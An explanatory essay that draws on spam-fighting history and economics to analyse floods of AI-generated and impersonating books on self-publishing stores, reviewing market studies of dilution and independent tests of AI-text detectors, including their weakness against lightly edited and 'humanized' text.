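# What spam fighting teaches about defending platforms against floods of AI-generated content

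## Spam, floods and how defences are measured

Spam is uninvited material sent or posted in bulk for gain. It is best known from email, but it appears wherever strangers can publish at little cost, including search results, customer reviews, social networks and online bookshops. *The History of Digital Spam* (Ferrara, 2019) defines spam broadly enough to cover all of these, as any attempt to manipulate people or a computer system by injecting unwanted content to the spammer's advantage.

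Email providers, search engines and review sites have fought spam for more than twenty years. Platforms that publish books now face a version of the same problem because of language models, which are programs that write fluent text. A flood occurs when submissions arrive faster than a platform or its users can judge them, because each costs almost nothing to make. Impersonation means selling under the name or identity of a real person, or of an invented person presented as real.

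### Why spam pays

A spammer makes money whenever

*V* × *r* × *p* > *C*

where *V* is the number of items sent, *r* is the response rate (the share of items that lead to a purchase, or to whatever else the spammer is after), *p* is the profit on each response before the cost of sending, and *C* is the whole cost of making and sending the *V* items. Writing *c* for the cost per item, *C* ÷ *V*, turns the condition into *r* > *c* ÷ *p*. The right-hand side is the break-even response rate.

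If each sale earns $20, a leaflet that costs 50 cents to print and post needs one buyer in 40 to break even, while an email that costs a ten-thousandth of a cent needs one in 20 million. A rate that low is realistic, since one pharmacy campaign that researchers tracked drew about one attempted purchase per 12 million messages. The break-even rate falls in proportion to *c*. If production gets a hundred times cheaper, an offer that appeals to a hundredth as many people becomes worth sending, so much of the extra volume will be material that was previously too poor to send.

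Defences can act on any term. Filters and lower placement in search results reduce *r*, upload caps limit *V*, pressure on payment processors reduces *p*, and fees or identity checks raise *C*. The formula also shows why a filter alone is seldom enough. A filter that stops 99 messages in 100 divides the response rate by 100, but if that rate is still above break-even, the spammer can recover the lost income by sending 100 times as many messages.

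Most of the cost of spam falls on people other than the spammers. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimate that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertise gross about $200 million. That is close to $100 of cost for every dollar of revenue, and the true ratio is probably higher, because the revenue figure covers the whole world and the cost figure only the United States. Rao and Reiley add that the cost would be much higher if companies had not invested in anti-spam technology.

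### Email, search and reviews

Ferrara traces email spam to 1978, when the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation announced a new machine to more than 400 users of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In 1994 the law firm Canter & Siegel advertised its immigration services in over 6,000 discussion groups on the Usenet network at once. The firm went out of business and Canter lost his licence to practise. Disgrace of that sort stopped working as the community grew, and by the late 1990s junk email was a general nuisance. Mail providers responded with keyword rules and blocklists, which are shared lists of addresses or domains whose traffic a server refuses. They later added classifiers, which are programs that score an item and assign it to a class such as spam or not spam. They also added authentication, which checks that a message comes from the internet domain it names. By 2019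 Ferrara judged detection at the large providers to be nearly perfect. Outsiders have trouble testing that judgement because the providers keep their methods secret, partly to stop spammers from studying them.

In Ferrara's timeline, search manipulation begins around 1998. Google's PageRank treated a link to a page as a vote for it, so spammers built link farms, clusters of sites that exist to link to pages their owners want to promote. Others wrote pages purely to match popular searches. Search companies responded mainly with demotion, which leaves a page online but ranks it where few people look. Google's Panda update of 2011 demoted sites full of text with little substance, and its Penguin update of 2012 targeted manipulative links. Spammers also adapted link farms to social networks, where they reportedly controlled millions of fake accounts created to follow other accounts and make them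 look popular.

Fake reviews arrived with online shopping, and Ferrara dates them from 2005. Sellers praised their own products and smeared their rivals'. Accounts created only for this purpose were easy to spot because they posted many reviews and bought nothing, so spammers turned to hacked accounts and to paying real customers to review things they had never tried. Markets for such reviews grew up in the late 2000s, and the big shopping sites sued them. Researchers had few confirmed fakes for training a classifier. Jindal and Liu used near-duplicate reviews as their examples of fakes, because review spammers save labour by reposting the same text with small changes.

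### Counting a filter's mistakes

A false positive is a legitimate message, page, review, book or account that a defence blocks, hides or removes. A false negative is an abusive item that a defence lets through. The base rate is the share of all items that are abusive before any filter acts. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are abusive.

Suppose a bookshop receives 10,000 new titles in a week and 200 of them are abusive, a base rate of 2%. Its classifier catches 90% of the abusive titles and wrongly flags 2% of the legitimate ones.

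| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 180 | 20 (false negatives) | 200 |
| Legitimate | 196 (false positives) | 9,604 | 9,800 |
| Total | 376 | 9,624 | 10,000 |

Precision is 180 out of 376, or 48%. More than half of the books that this fairly good classifier flags are legitimate, because legitimate books are so much more numerous than abusive ones. In a week when half the titles are abusive, the same classifier flags 4,500 abusive titles and 100 legitimate ones, a precision of 98%. A precision figure from one platform is therefore a poor guide to precision on another with a different base rate.

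Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is an even worse guide. The classifier in the table is right 97.8% of the time, but a filter that flagged nothing would be right 98% of the time. Ferrara reports that common methods of detecting fake reviews generally exceed 98% accuracy, but that figure means little unless we know how many of the test reviews were fake. Ferrara also quotes Cisco's advertised claim that its email appliance catches over 99.9% of spam and makes fewer than one false positive in a million. This claim is more useful because it covers both kinds of error, though it comes from the company selling the appliance.

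Reducing one of the two errors increases the other. A classifier usually produces a score, and its operator chooses the threshold above which to act. A stricter threshold catches more abuse but also more innocent people. The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake does. A recipient can retrieve a misfiled message from the junk folder, but if a shop closes an author's account by mistake, the author loses the income from every book in it.

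False negatives are also harder to count than false positives. A platform can estimate precision by having staff check a sample of the items it flagged, but false negatives are mixed in with everything that passed. In the example, they make up 20 of the 9,624 titles that passed, so a checker would have to examine about 480 of those titles, on average, to find one.

### How a self-publishing store works

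Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP) is Amazon's self-publishing service. It is free to use, according to Amazon's *Earn more with us*, and Amazon prints paper copies only when customers order them, so a new title needs no stock and no money in advance. The seller opens an account with a real name and tax details, and Amazon may also ask for a passport or driving licence, according to its *Verify your identity*. The seller then creates a listing with a title, description, cover, price and an author's name.

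Account holders can choose any author name for a book. According to *Authors & Contributors*, Amazon permits pen names and promises to keep the account holder's real name off the site, though it may ask for proof of rights to the book after publication. The main author field cannot change once the book is out. Amazon describes the author's name as one of the most common ways customers search, which gives impostors a reason to use a known name. Amazon advises anyone whose name resembles a popular author's to consider a pen name, a middle name or an initial, which helps honest authors avoid confusion but does not stop impostors.

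Each listing carries a sales rank. Amazon's *Sales Ranking* explains that the rank compares a book's customer activity with that of other books, gives recent activity more weight and changes at least once a day. One sale barely changes a very popular book's rank but can greatly improve an obscure book's, so a few buyers can move a new book up the list in a category with few sales. Amazon leaves out activity that may not reflect real demand, such as cancelled orders. Customer reviews on the same page influence shoppers directly, but Amazon tells sellers that neither reviews nor page views affect the rank.

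Amazon pays e-book royalties at one of two rates. The 35% option covers prices from $0.99 upwards. The 70% option is available for sales in certain territories, and since 7 July 2026 it has covered prices from $2.99 to $12.99 on Amazon.com. Amazon's *eBook List Price Requirements* previously set the ceiling at $9.99. Under the 70% option only, Amazon subtracts a delivery charge that depends on file size. By the calculation in Amazon's *eBook Royalties*, a 99-cent e-book earns its publisher 35 cents where no sales tax applies. In Amazon's examples, a $2.99 e-book earns $1.79 and a 250-page paperback at $9.99 earns $1.99.

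The other source of income is Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's e-book subscription. For $11.99 a month, an American subscriber can borrow up to 20 titles at a time from a catalogue that Amazon puts at more than 4 million books, audiobooks, comics and magazines. *Kindle Unlimited is dropping the Unlimited to go Plus* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Amazon renamed the service Kindle Plus, or Kindle+, in October 2026 and kept the rules and the price. Self-published books get in through KDP Select, a free 90-day enrolment described in Amazon's *KDP Select Benefits*. During those 90 days the publisher may not distribute the e-book anywhere else, though Amazon has made an exception for public libraries since September 2025, according to New Shelves' *Kindle Unlimited Authors Can Now Distribute eBooks to Libraries* (2025).

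Amazon pays for borrowed books out of a monthly fund. Under Amazon's *Royalties in Kindle+*, each publisher's share depends on how many pages subscribers read, or hear as audio, for the first time. Amazon forbids authors to reward subscribers for reading. According to Written Word Media, a marketing firm for authors, the fund grew from $2.5 million in July 2014 to $58.1 million in June 2025. Amazon reports total KDP Select author earnings of $67.0 million for June 2026. Written Word Media divides American royalties by American pages to get a rate of about 0.43 cents a page for June 2025. At that rate, a 300-page book earns about $1.29 if a subscriber finishes it, more than three times the royalty on a 99-cent sale, and about 9 cents if the subscriber gives up after 20 pages.

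Since the start of 2020 the fund has doubled, while the rate per page on Written Word Media's list has stayed between about 0.40 and 0.48 cents, apart from one evident misprint. Amazon reviews the size of the fund each month and seems to set it roughly in line with the reading it has to pay for. If so, pages read in junk books don't reduce the pay for every other page as they would if the fund were fixed, and other authors lose less through the rate than through readers spending their hours elsewhere. This loss of readers is called dilution, a fall in the sales or attention an average work gets because works multiply faster than buyers' spending.

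### What generated text changes

Email spammers could write one message and send it millions of times, so the writing cost almost nothing per copy. Books need a new text for each title, because a shop has little use for a million copies of the same listing. If a human-made novel costs $500 in time, editing and cover art and sells for $1.79, it has to sell 280 copies to break even. A generated novel that costs $2 has to sell two at the same price. These costs are invented, but at any plausible figures the generated novel needs fewer sales to break even, so a publisher can profit from a large catalogue in which hardly any titles sell.

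Language models save email and review spammers the expense of varied text. A spammer used to choose between repeating a text, which filters detect, and paying people to write new ones. A language model can produce ten thousand reviews that share no sentence, which removes the near-duplicates that Jindal and Liu used as their examples of fakes. Clumsy prose also stops being a warning sign for filters and readers. Keyword rules work less well too, because a model can word the same message without the listed terms.

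A model can also invent an author to go with the text, complete with a name, a life story, a style and a list of earlier titles. A 2006 experiment at Indiana University, which Ferrara recounts, suggests how much a trusted identity helps a deceiver. Fraudulent emails asking for university login details succeeded 16% of the time when they came from an unknown sender, and 72% of the time when they appeared to come from a friend. The experiment is old and concerned passwords, and people trust a stranger's name on a book cover less than a friend's name on an email. But attackers then had to find out who the friends were and write accordingly, and software now does that sort of work cheaply.

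AI helps much less with distributing spam or books than with writing them. Spam still has to leave from some server, a book still has to be published through some account, and the royalties have to reach a person who can spend them. Defences that look at senders, behaviour and money do not depend on how the text reads.

An AI-text detector is a classifier that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Even a perfect one would not answer the question in the table above, which is whether the text is abusive. An honest author may publish generated text and label it as such, and a human ghostwriter can write a book under a stolen name. Until a platform decides which of these it counts as abusive, it cannot measure the base rate of abuse or tell which of its decisions were errors.

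## How generated books and false authors reach buyers

A generated book reaches its buyer by the same route as any other self-published book. Only the writing has become much quicker.

### From prompt to payout

The seller starts with something people already search for, such as a popular kind of romance novel or a name in the news. When Joseph Lelyveld, a former executive editor of The New York Times, died in January 2024, at least half a dozen biographies of him appeared on Amazon within days, several of them on sale the day he died, the Deccan Herald reported. His brother found invented facts in them, including a claim that he had reported from Vietnam.

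Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues describe online communities that trade detailed recipes for turning a one-line premise into a finished novel (*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, 2026). Reimers and Waldfogel mention a commercial service that promises a formatted book in under 30 minutes (*AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, 2026). A romance writer who uses the name Coral Hart generated a book in 45 minutes during a video interview with The New York Times, according to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 (*AI生成的书卖不动，却让人类作者更穷了*, 2026).

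The seller then fills in the listing and chooses an author's name. Amazon asks at this stage whether a model generated the text but does not show shoppers the answer. It also caps new titles at two a week in each format, according to Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026).

Once the book is on sale, buyers have to find it. Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026) reports that Hart told The Guardian the algorithm favours authors who can release a new book at least once a month. That fits a sales rank weighted towards recent activity, because each launch brings a burst of new sales. A large catalogue also matches more searches. Rogelberg's *They're likely to get squeezed* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Tuhin Chakrabarty as saying that a little-known author's book may not even appear among the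 related titles, because so many generated books match the same keywords.

Shoppers can judge the book by its cover, description, reviews and a short preview. Many don't have to decide whether it is worth the price, because Kindle Unlimited subscribers can read books in the program without buying them. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated in the January version of their paper that 51% of the e-books released on Amazon between 2020 and 2025 were in Kindle Unlimited.

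The payout on each title can be small. Hart reportedly sold about 50,000 copies of more than 200 novels in a year, an average of fewer than 250 each. If each copy had earned the $1.79 that Amazon's example gives for a $2.99 e-book, the average novel would have brought in less than $450 and the whole catalogue about $90,000. Few people would write a novel for $450, but more would accept that amount for 45 minutes' work.

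Most bulk publishers do far worse. In eight narrow categories that Reimers and Waldfogel collected in full, 36 authors had published nothing before 2024 and at least 50 books since. One of them had 456 titles with 37 customer ratings in total. The other 35 authors' books had no ratings.

A generated book that sells nothing at first may still make money later, because it costs nothing to keep on sale. A generated biography of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk came out in February 2025. After Kirk was killed that September, it became an Amazon best seller and probably sold thousands of copies, according to the New York Times article quoted in Pixel Envy's *Amazon Will Print Book-Length A.I. Gibberish on Demand*. Amazon took it down after dozens of scathing reviews.

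### Which books deceive their buyers

A listing is deceptive if it makes a false claim that would affect a shopper's decision to buy. Many generated books are sold without such claims, and some of the most deceptive listings are for competently written books.

The clearest deception is a book sold under a real author's name. In August 2023 a reader alerted Jane Friedman, who writes and teaches about the publishing business, to several books on Amazon that carried her name. She had not written them, and they looked AI-generated. Amazon asked her for a trademark registration and declined to remove the books when she said she had none. It removed them after she made the dispute public. Friedman told NPR (2024) that she earns most of her money from newsletters and classes. She stood to lose more than book sales, because a potential customer who read one of the fakes might look for a better teacher.

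Impostors can use names that only resemble the real author's. In 2026 the technology journalist Joanna Stern found ten generated e-books capitalizing on her new book in Apple's store, one of them by "Joana Stern". Apple removed them after she complained, but at least three more appeared within about a month, as Daring Fireball's *Apple Books and Amazon Are Lousy With AI-Generated Books* (2026) recounts. Well-known victims can sometimes get a faster response. The journalist Kara Swisher got Amazon to remove generated biographies of her by writing to its chief executive.

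Invented experts are harder to judge because Amazon allows pen names. "Blake Whiting" published 13 books on archaeology and ancient history in one week in the autumn of 2025, priced at $28.99 in hardback and $7.99 on Kindle. In The American Scholar's *Who Is Blake Whiting?*, Andrew Lawler, who had reported on many of the same subjects, found no biography, website or university post for Whiting. The books' introductions give false first-person accounts of how Whiting came across each discovery during research.

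Lawler showed one of the books to the archaeologist Eric Cline, who is best known for his work on its subject. Cline called it "a complete rip off", with no footnotes or bibliography, but said it "reads beautifully and is accurate". Customers praised the Whiting books too. Readers may therefore have found the text reasonably useful while being wrong about who wrote it, and without footnotes a layman has little besides the author's name to judge it by. The scholars lose more, since Lawler doubts that a publisher will want a second book on the same excavation. Amazon declined to comment on the Whiting titles, which exceeded the limit of ten a week that Lawler says it applied at the time.

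Whiting is not the only case. In about a week, Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found 517 children's non-fiction books that seemed partly or wholly AI-generated. Their prolific authors had synthetic profile pictures, and some of the reviews looked fake.

Unauthorized biographies and summaries mostly use real people's names in the title, not the author line. Kashmir Hill, a New York Times reporter, learned in 2026 that Amazon had been selling "The Biography of Kashmir Hill" since August 2025. The hardback cost $26.99 and contained 90 pages of public facts and padding. It described at length how she makes her coffee, although her husband makes it. The title does not indicate that Hill wrote or approved the book, but a hasty buyer could easily assume she had helped. She never found out who made it.

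Bill Johns, a retired cybersecurity consultant, produces generated books under his own name. He has 445 of them on Amazon, adds about ten a month and is content if some never sell a copy, according to Making Book's *Well, why not?*.

The same is true of the $4.99 "Summary of Joseph Cox's Dark Wire" that Cox, a journalist, found and bought. As its title promised, it summarized each chapter of his book in a few pages, though Cox had every reason to resent it. At the other extreme, Sarah Kendzior (2026) found a "biography" of herself that reproduced her own book nearly word for word under a made-up author's name. That is ordinary copyright infringement with a false author added, and a seller could have done it without AI.

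Hart's novels mainly add volume. Romance writers have always used pen names, often several at once, and a reader who wants a romance gets one. Hart told The Guardian of authors who employ more than a dozen ghostwriters, so a single name on the cover has never guaranteed a single writer. The listings are more questionable because they leave out whether a book contains generated text. None of the 14,419 novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues examined disclosed this. Some readers plainly care, since they voice suspicions of AI authorship in their reviews. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) studies such reviews of technical and trade non-fiction. Whether silence counts as deception depends on what a buyer may reasonably assume, and that will change as generated books become common.

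These cases call for different defences. A check on author names would have helped Friedman but done nothing about Hart. A cap on uploads would slow Hart and Whiting but not an impostor with a single title.

### How large the flood is

The economists Reimers and Waldfogel used Amazon's advanced search to count new e-books in each of 30 categories for every month from 2020 to 2025. About 100,000 English-language titles came out each month until mid-2022, and more than 300,000 did by late 2025. Non-fiction grew fastest. The busiest month of 2025 had 9.1 times as many new travel books and 5.3 times as many new self-help books as the busiest month of 2022.

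Amazon disputes the count and told Hill that its internal figures did not show that much growth, but it would not share them, according to FlowingData (2026). The totals add up the categories, so a book listed in two of them may be counted twice. Amazon also rounds large search results, which the economists got around by counting subcategories. Neither problem would obviously make a flat trend look like a tripling. Registrations of ISBNs, the book trade's standard identifiers, fell between 2023 and 2024, but many people who self-publish e-books never get one.

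The timing points to language models, and Reimers and Waldfogel tested this directly. They ran roughly the first 1,000 words of 48,193 books through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, and counted a book as AI unless the detector judged the passage wholly human. The AI share was close to zero through 2022, then rose to 30% during 2023, 45% during 2024 and above 60% during 2025. If human output had stayed at 100,000 titles a month and AI had supplied the rest of the 300,000, the AI share would have been 67%, which roughly agrees with the detector results.

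Few people read most of these books. AI books in the sample averaged 5.9 customer ratings, compared with 81.9 for the others. Much of that gap arises because AI books are newer and fall in different categories, but after allowing for both, Reimers and Waldfogel still estimate that AI books get 61% fewer ratings. Comparing books by the same author removes about 60% to 65% of the gap, so most of it is due to weaker authors being more likely to use AI. An author's AI books also do worse than the same author's other work, though this shortfall shrank between 2023 and 2025.

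### Dilution in genre fiction

Chakrabarty and colleagues studied how these books affect the rest of the market. They drew a random sample of self-published genre fiction, such as romance, fantasy and crime, released between January 2023 and March 2026. They excluded titles that had never ranked better than 1.5 million on Amazon, which sell essentially nothing. They obtained the full text of the remaining 14,419 books, ran it through Pangram chapter by chapter, and matched each book to daily sales figures from one of the five largest publishers. The table gives each group's share over the launch period, which they define as any pre-orders plus the first 90 days on sale.

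| Text that Pangram flagged | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

Books with a lot of generated text sell worse than average, but their share of all copies sold rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. A few sell very well. The most successful sold 80,431 copies for $643,000, and just eight titles under one author name brought in $1.7 million before Amazon's cut. This is very different from Hart's method, and it suggests that the highest earnings come from a handful of books that readers want.

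Between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, the number of books that sold at least one copy in a quarter grew 19.2-fold, while quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by about 54%. Chakrabarty and colleagues call this dilution.

However, the 54% is a poor measure of AI's effect because the sample contains only books released since January 2023. Every book was new in the first quarter, but most were old three years later. Older books usually sell less than new ones, so revenue per book would probably have fallen even without AI-generated books. The catalogue would also have grown 13-fold over the 13 quarters if authors had released the same number of books every quarter. It actually grew 38.3-fold, about three times as much.

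Comparing launch periods avoids this problem because it matches books of the same age. Revenue per selling book was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in six of eight genre groups. Among books in which Pangram detected no AI text, it was lower in seven of the eight. The second result is more important because poor sales of books with detected AI text cannot explain it.

Revenue per book rose in 2024 for all three groups in the table, while the share of AI titles was also rising, then fell below its 2023 level in 2025. The 2024 rise would be unexpected if each new AI book simply took a little revenue from every other book.

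The study's main evidence that the two trends are linked comes from comparing genres and months with more and fewer AI titles. Books with no AI text held about 88% of the top 25 places where AI titles were least common, and about 63% where they were most common. Some of that drop would occur even if AI books took no sales from other books, because a genre with more AI books will have more of them in its top 25. The earnings figures are better evidence. In the group that combines fantasy, the supernatural and horror, which AI reached last and least, launch revenue for books without AI text rose 35% between 2023 and 2025. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that a slump across the whole market would have hurt these books too. That is reasonable, but it rests on one group out of eight, and a genre can have a few good years for unrelated reasons.

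Books without AI text outsell AI books by a smaller margin in genres where more titles are in Kindle Unlimited, and the difference is 8.5 percentage points of sales. That fits the idea that subscribers, who pay nothing extra to try a book, are more willing to try unknown authors. But the sales data do not separate borrowed copies from bought ones. If the totals include borrowed copies, the study values them at full price, though an author earns only a few cents from a borrower who gives up early.

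None of this proves that AI books caused the fall, and Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their comparisons as associations. Prices, advertising costs, readers' tastes and the cost of living all changed between 2023 and 2025, and may have changed differently across genres. The sales data are private, and the publisher that supplied them has an interest in the answer. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a 2025 copyright case, an American judge suggested that dilution could decide whether companies may train AI on books without permission, but noted that the plaintiffs had brought no evidence of it.

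Both studies use Pangram to label books, so an error peculiar to that detector would affect both. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* warns that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how the text was made. Even a correct label describes only the prose. If a model plots a whole novel and the novelist writes every sentence by hand, the book will be labeled wholly human. Whiting's books and Johns's would probably get the same label, though only Whiting's have a false author. The studies therefore don't show how many buyers were deceived.

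### Readers' gains and authors' losses

Reimers and Waldfogel are more optimistic, concluding that generated books have left readers somewhat better off. They also find that authors who were active before language models have released more books since 2024, and that the human-written books in the sample attract as many ratings as they used to.

Part of this is compatible with dilution. Authors can publish more and earn less from each book, and readers can enjoy a wider choice while authors' incomes fall. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept that readers may gain from variety and lower prices. The findings on human-written books are harder to reconcile, since Reimers and Waldfogel find their popularity stable and Chakrabarty and colleagues find their revenue falling. Reimers and Waldfogel cover every kind of book and estimate how many ratings each will have collected six years after release,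 while Chakrabarty and colleagues cover genre fiction and measure revenue in the first three months. Genre fiction may have fared worse than books in general.

The estimate of readers' gain has changed a good deal. It is a percentage change in consumer surplus, the difference between the most that readers would have paid for their books and what they did pay. The January 2026 version of the paper compared a market made up entirely of books like those of 2020 to 2022 with one made up entirely of books like those of 2023 to 2025, and its abstract put the gain at "a quarter to a half". In May, the paper's publisher, the National Bureau of Economic Research, put out a summary, *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), which describes the same comparison with much smaller gains. A revision of the paper that month used the detector's labels and estimated only how much each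 year's AI books added to the human ones.

| Version | Comparison | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 2020–22 books against the same number of 2023–25 books | −13% |
| | The same, with the actual rise in numbers | +21% |
| | The same, with three times as many books | +53% |
| NBER summary, May 2026 | The same three comparisons | −13%, about +5%, about +10% |
| Revision, May 2026 | Each year's books with and without the AI ones | +0.44% (2023), +3.26% (2024), +7.23% (2025) |

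The paper also has a new title, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), which replaces "Quality" with "Usage". "Usage" is more accurate because the study measures how many people rated a book. The abstract says that AI books raised consumer surplus "only modestly".

The 7.23% is the most relevant figure for 2025, but the model behind it could not have produced a loss. Reimers and Waldfogel use a nested logit, a standard model of how people choose among many products. In it, consumer surplus is proportional to

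ln(1 + *S*^(1−σ))

where *S* is the sum of e^(δ/(1−σ)) over all the books on offer, δ is a book's appeal, worked out from its ratings, and σ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when readers treat books as more interchangeable. Every extra book adds something positive to *S*, however bad the book is, so taking the AI books away always lowers the total. Readers in the model see all the books at once and lose no time searching. The cost that a flood is most likely to impose on them, the trouble of finding a good book among the bad ones, is missing.

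The calculation also assumes that nobody who used AI would have published without it. Some surely would have, and counting the books they would have published anyway would reduce the estimated gain.

The model can estimate the size of readers' gain, but the result depends on σ, which measures how closely readers see books as substitutes. The main estimate uses 0.443, from the economists' earlier research. With σ at 0.25 the gain for 2025 is 9.8%, and at 0.75 it is 3.2%. Other authors lose more when σ is higher, because a new title then mostly takes sales from existing books and adds little to readers' enjoyment. Genre fiction seems likely to be more interchangeable than books in general, given how loyal its readers are to familiar plots. If so, the readers' gain there is at the low end and the authors' loss at the high end.

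Deceived buyers count towards the gain too. The model estimates a book's appeal from its number of ratings, whether they are good or bad, so each angry customer who called the Charlie Kirk biography a scam would have raised its estimated value to readers.

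## Filters that read the content

Spammers could get past the early keyword rules by changing the spelling of a word. Bayesian filters replaced those rules with statistics. Such a filter first counts how often each word appears in a set of spam messages and in a set of legitimate ones. Researchers at Stanford and Microsoft published a version in 1998, and the programmer Paul Graham popularized the method in a 2002 essay, *A Plan for Spam*.

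### The Bayesian spam filter

Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability on new evidence, turns the word counts into a score:

odds of spam = [*P*(spam) ÷ *P*(legitimate)] × [*P*(*w*₁ | spam) ÷ *P*(*w*₁ | legitimate)] × [*P*(*w*₂ | spam) ÷ *P*(*w*₂ | legitimate)] × …

The first bracket is the base rate of spam, written as odds. *P*(*w*₁ | spam) is the share of spam messages that contain the word *w*₁. Each later bracket is above 1 if its word is more common in spam than in ordinary mail, and below 1 if it is less common.

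Suppose half of all mail is spam, which makes the first bracket 1, and a message contains these three words. The shares are invented.

| Word | Share of spam with the word | Share of legitimate mail with the word | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 5% | 0.1% | 50 |
| free | 20% | 5% | 4 |
| Tuesday | 1% | 5% | 0.2 |

Multiplying the ratios gives 50 × 4 × 0.2 = 40, so the odds are 40 to 1 that the message is spam. That is a probability of 40 ÷ 41, or about 98%, and a filter that acts at 90% sends the message to the junk folder. For a user who gets only one spam message in ten, the first bracket is 1 ÷ 9. The same words then give odds of 4.4 to 1, or a probability of 82%, and the message reaches the inbox.

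The formula multiplies the ratios as if words appeared independently. But "cheap" and "pills" tend to appear together, so the filter counts some evidence twice and its scores come out too close to 0 or 1. This does little harm as long as the message falls on the right side of the threshold. Graham's version used only the 15 most telling words in each message and doubled the counts of words in legitimate mail to avoid blocking it. He reported that, on his own mail, the filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate ones.

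### Padding, pictures and user reports

Spammers responded by adding innocent words. Three more words with the same ratio as "Tuesday" would cut the odds of spam in the example from 40 to 0.32, a probability of 24%. Some spammers pasted in passages from novels or news stories, often in white letters on a white background so that the reader saw only the advertisement. This worked poorly against a filter that had learned from one person's mail, because the spammer had to guess which words that person's friends and colleagues used. The added words also stopped helping once users had marked enough of these messages as spam, and legitimate messages that contained them became slightly more likely to be classified as spam.

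Other spammers put the whole advertisement into a picture, so the filter had no words to count. Providers added software that reads text in images. Spammers then warped the letters, speckled the background and changed a few pixels in every copy so that no two files matched.

Large webmail companies got better evidence from their users. Each click on "report spam" gives the provider a new labeled example, and millions of people click it. Providers used these reports to train models that weigh a message's words together with its links, its layout and the sending server's record. A padded message or a picture still has to lead the reader to a shop, so it contains evidence the filter can use. Spammers tried to mislead the models by opening accounts and marking their own messages as "not spam". Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, described at least four large attempts to skew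 Gmail's classifier between late 2017 and early 2018.

Google claims that Gmail's defences stop more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware and block nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day, as SiliconANGLE's *Google’s new requirements for bulk email senders aimed at keeping Gmail spam-free* (2023) reports. At those rates, up to about 15 million unwanted emails could still reach inboxes every day. The claim also doesn't account for false positives, so it could be true even if Gmail sent a lot of legitimate mail to spam. It is also unclear how Google counts the spam it misses, since unreported spam is hard to distinguish from mail that recipients didn't mind.

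Google's 99.9% figure also reflects senders' records, not just the content of their messages. The company gave the figure while announcing stricter requirements for bulk senders, which suggests it did not expect reading messages to be enough.

### How AI-text detectors work

AI-text detectors can rely much less on telltale words than spam filters can, because language models use the same vocabulary as people. *Style as a Confound* (2026) sorts 13 publicly available detectors into three groups.

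The simplest measure how predictable a text is. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. The detector runs the text through a model and averages the log-probabilities of the tokens that actually occur:

(1 ÷ *n*) × Σ log *P*(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁ … *w*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *n* is the number of tokens. Generated text tends to score high because models mostly choose likely words, while people make odder choices.

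A text's subject also affects how surprising it is to a language model. A recipe for gravel soup is surprising whether a person or a machine wrote it. Zero-shot detectors, which need no training examples of their own, try to correct for this. One of them, Binoculars, divides the text's surprise by the surprise expected if a second model had chosen the words at the same points. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text.

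Trained classifiers learn to distinguish human from generated text using large collections of both. They resemble the Bayesian filter but use a neural network instead of word counts. Pangram, which both market studies of generated books used, and its competitor GPTZero are trained classifiers. None of the three methods depends on a watermark, a hidden signal that a model's maker can build into the model's output.

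All of these filters use style to infer whether a person or a machine wrote the text. They are therefore more likely to flag people who use common words and regular sentences, and to miss text from a machine that was told to write oddly.

### What independent tests found

Researchers can measure a detector's false positives by testing it on text from before capable language models existed, because anything it flags there is an error. Reimers and Waldfogel used Pangram and found a near-zero AI share in text from before 2023, which is good evidence that Pangram seldom flags ordinary published prose.

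*Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a study of the pages that AI search engines cite, tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts, a mixture of research abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news articles. Neither detector flagged any of them, and both caught every text that the researchers had generated with recent models. Zero errors in 200 is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 1.5%, which in a large bookshop would mean many human-written books wrongly flagged. The human texts came from a public benchmark, so the detector companies may have seen them before.

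*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero and Pangram had very low false-positive rates on whole essays when only the verdict "AI" was counted. Both detectors can also return "mixed". Counting "mixed" verdicts sharply raised Pangram's false-positive rate, and counting both "mixed" and less confident verdicts raised GPTZero's about tenfold. A platform that wants to catch partly generated books has to use these less reliable verdicts.

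Detectors do worst on human writing that a model has lightly edited. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) took research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, none of which Pangram flagged, and had a model lightly edit them. Pangram then flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, edited the same way, the figures were 80% and 49%. Whether these flags are errors depends on what the detector is meant to catch, because a model had edited the text but a person had done the research and writing. The detectors also flagged 9% to 15% of the published versions of the recent abstracts, and nobody knows how many of their authors had used a model.

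In the same study, fewer than 4% of generated rewrites remained detectable after going through a "humanizer", a program that rephrases text to evade detection. An honest author who uses a model to tidy the grammar is therefore much more likely to be flagged than a cheat who spends a few more minutes running a fully generated text through a humanizer.

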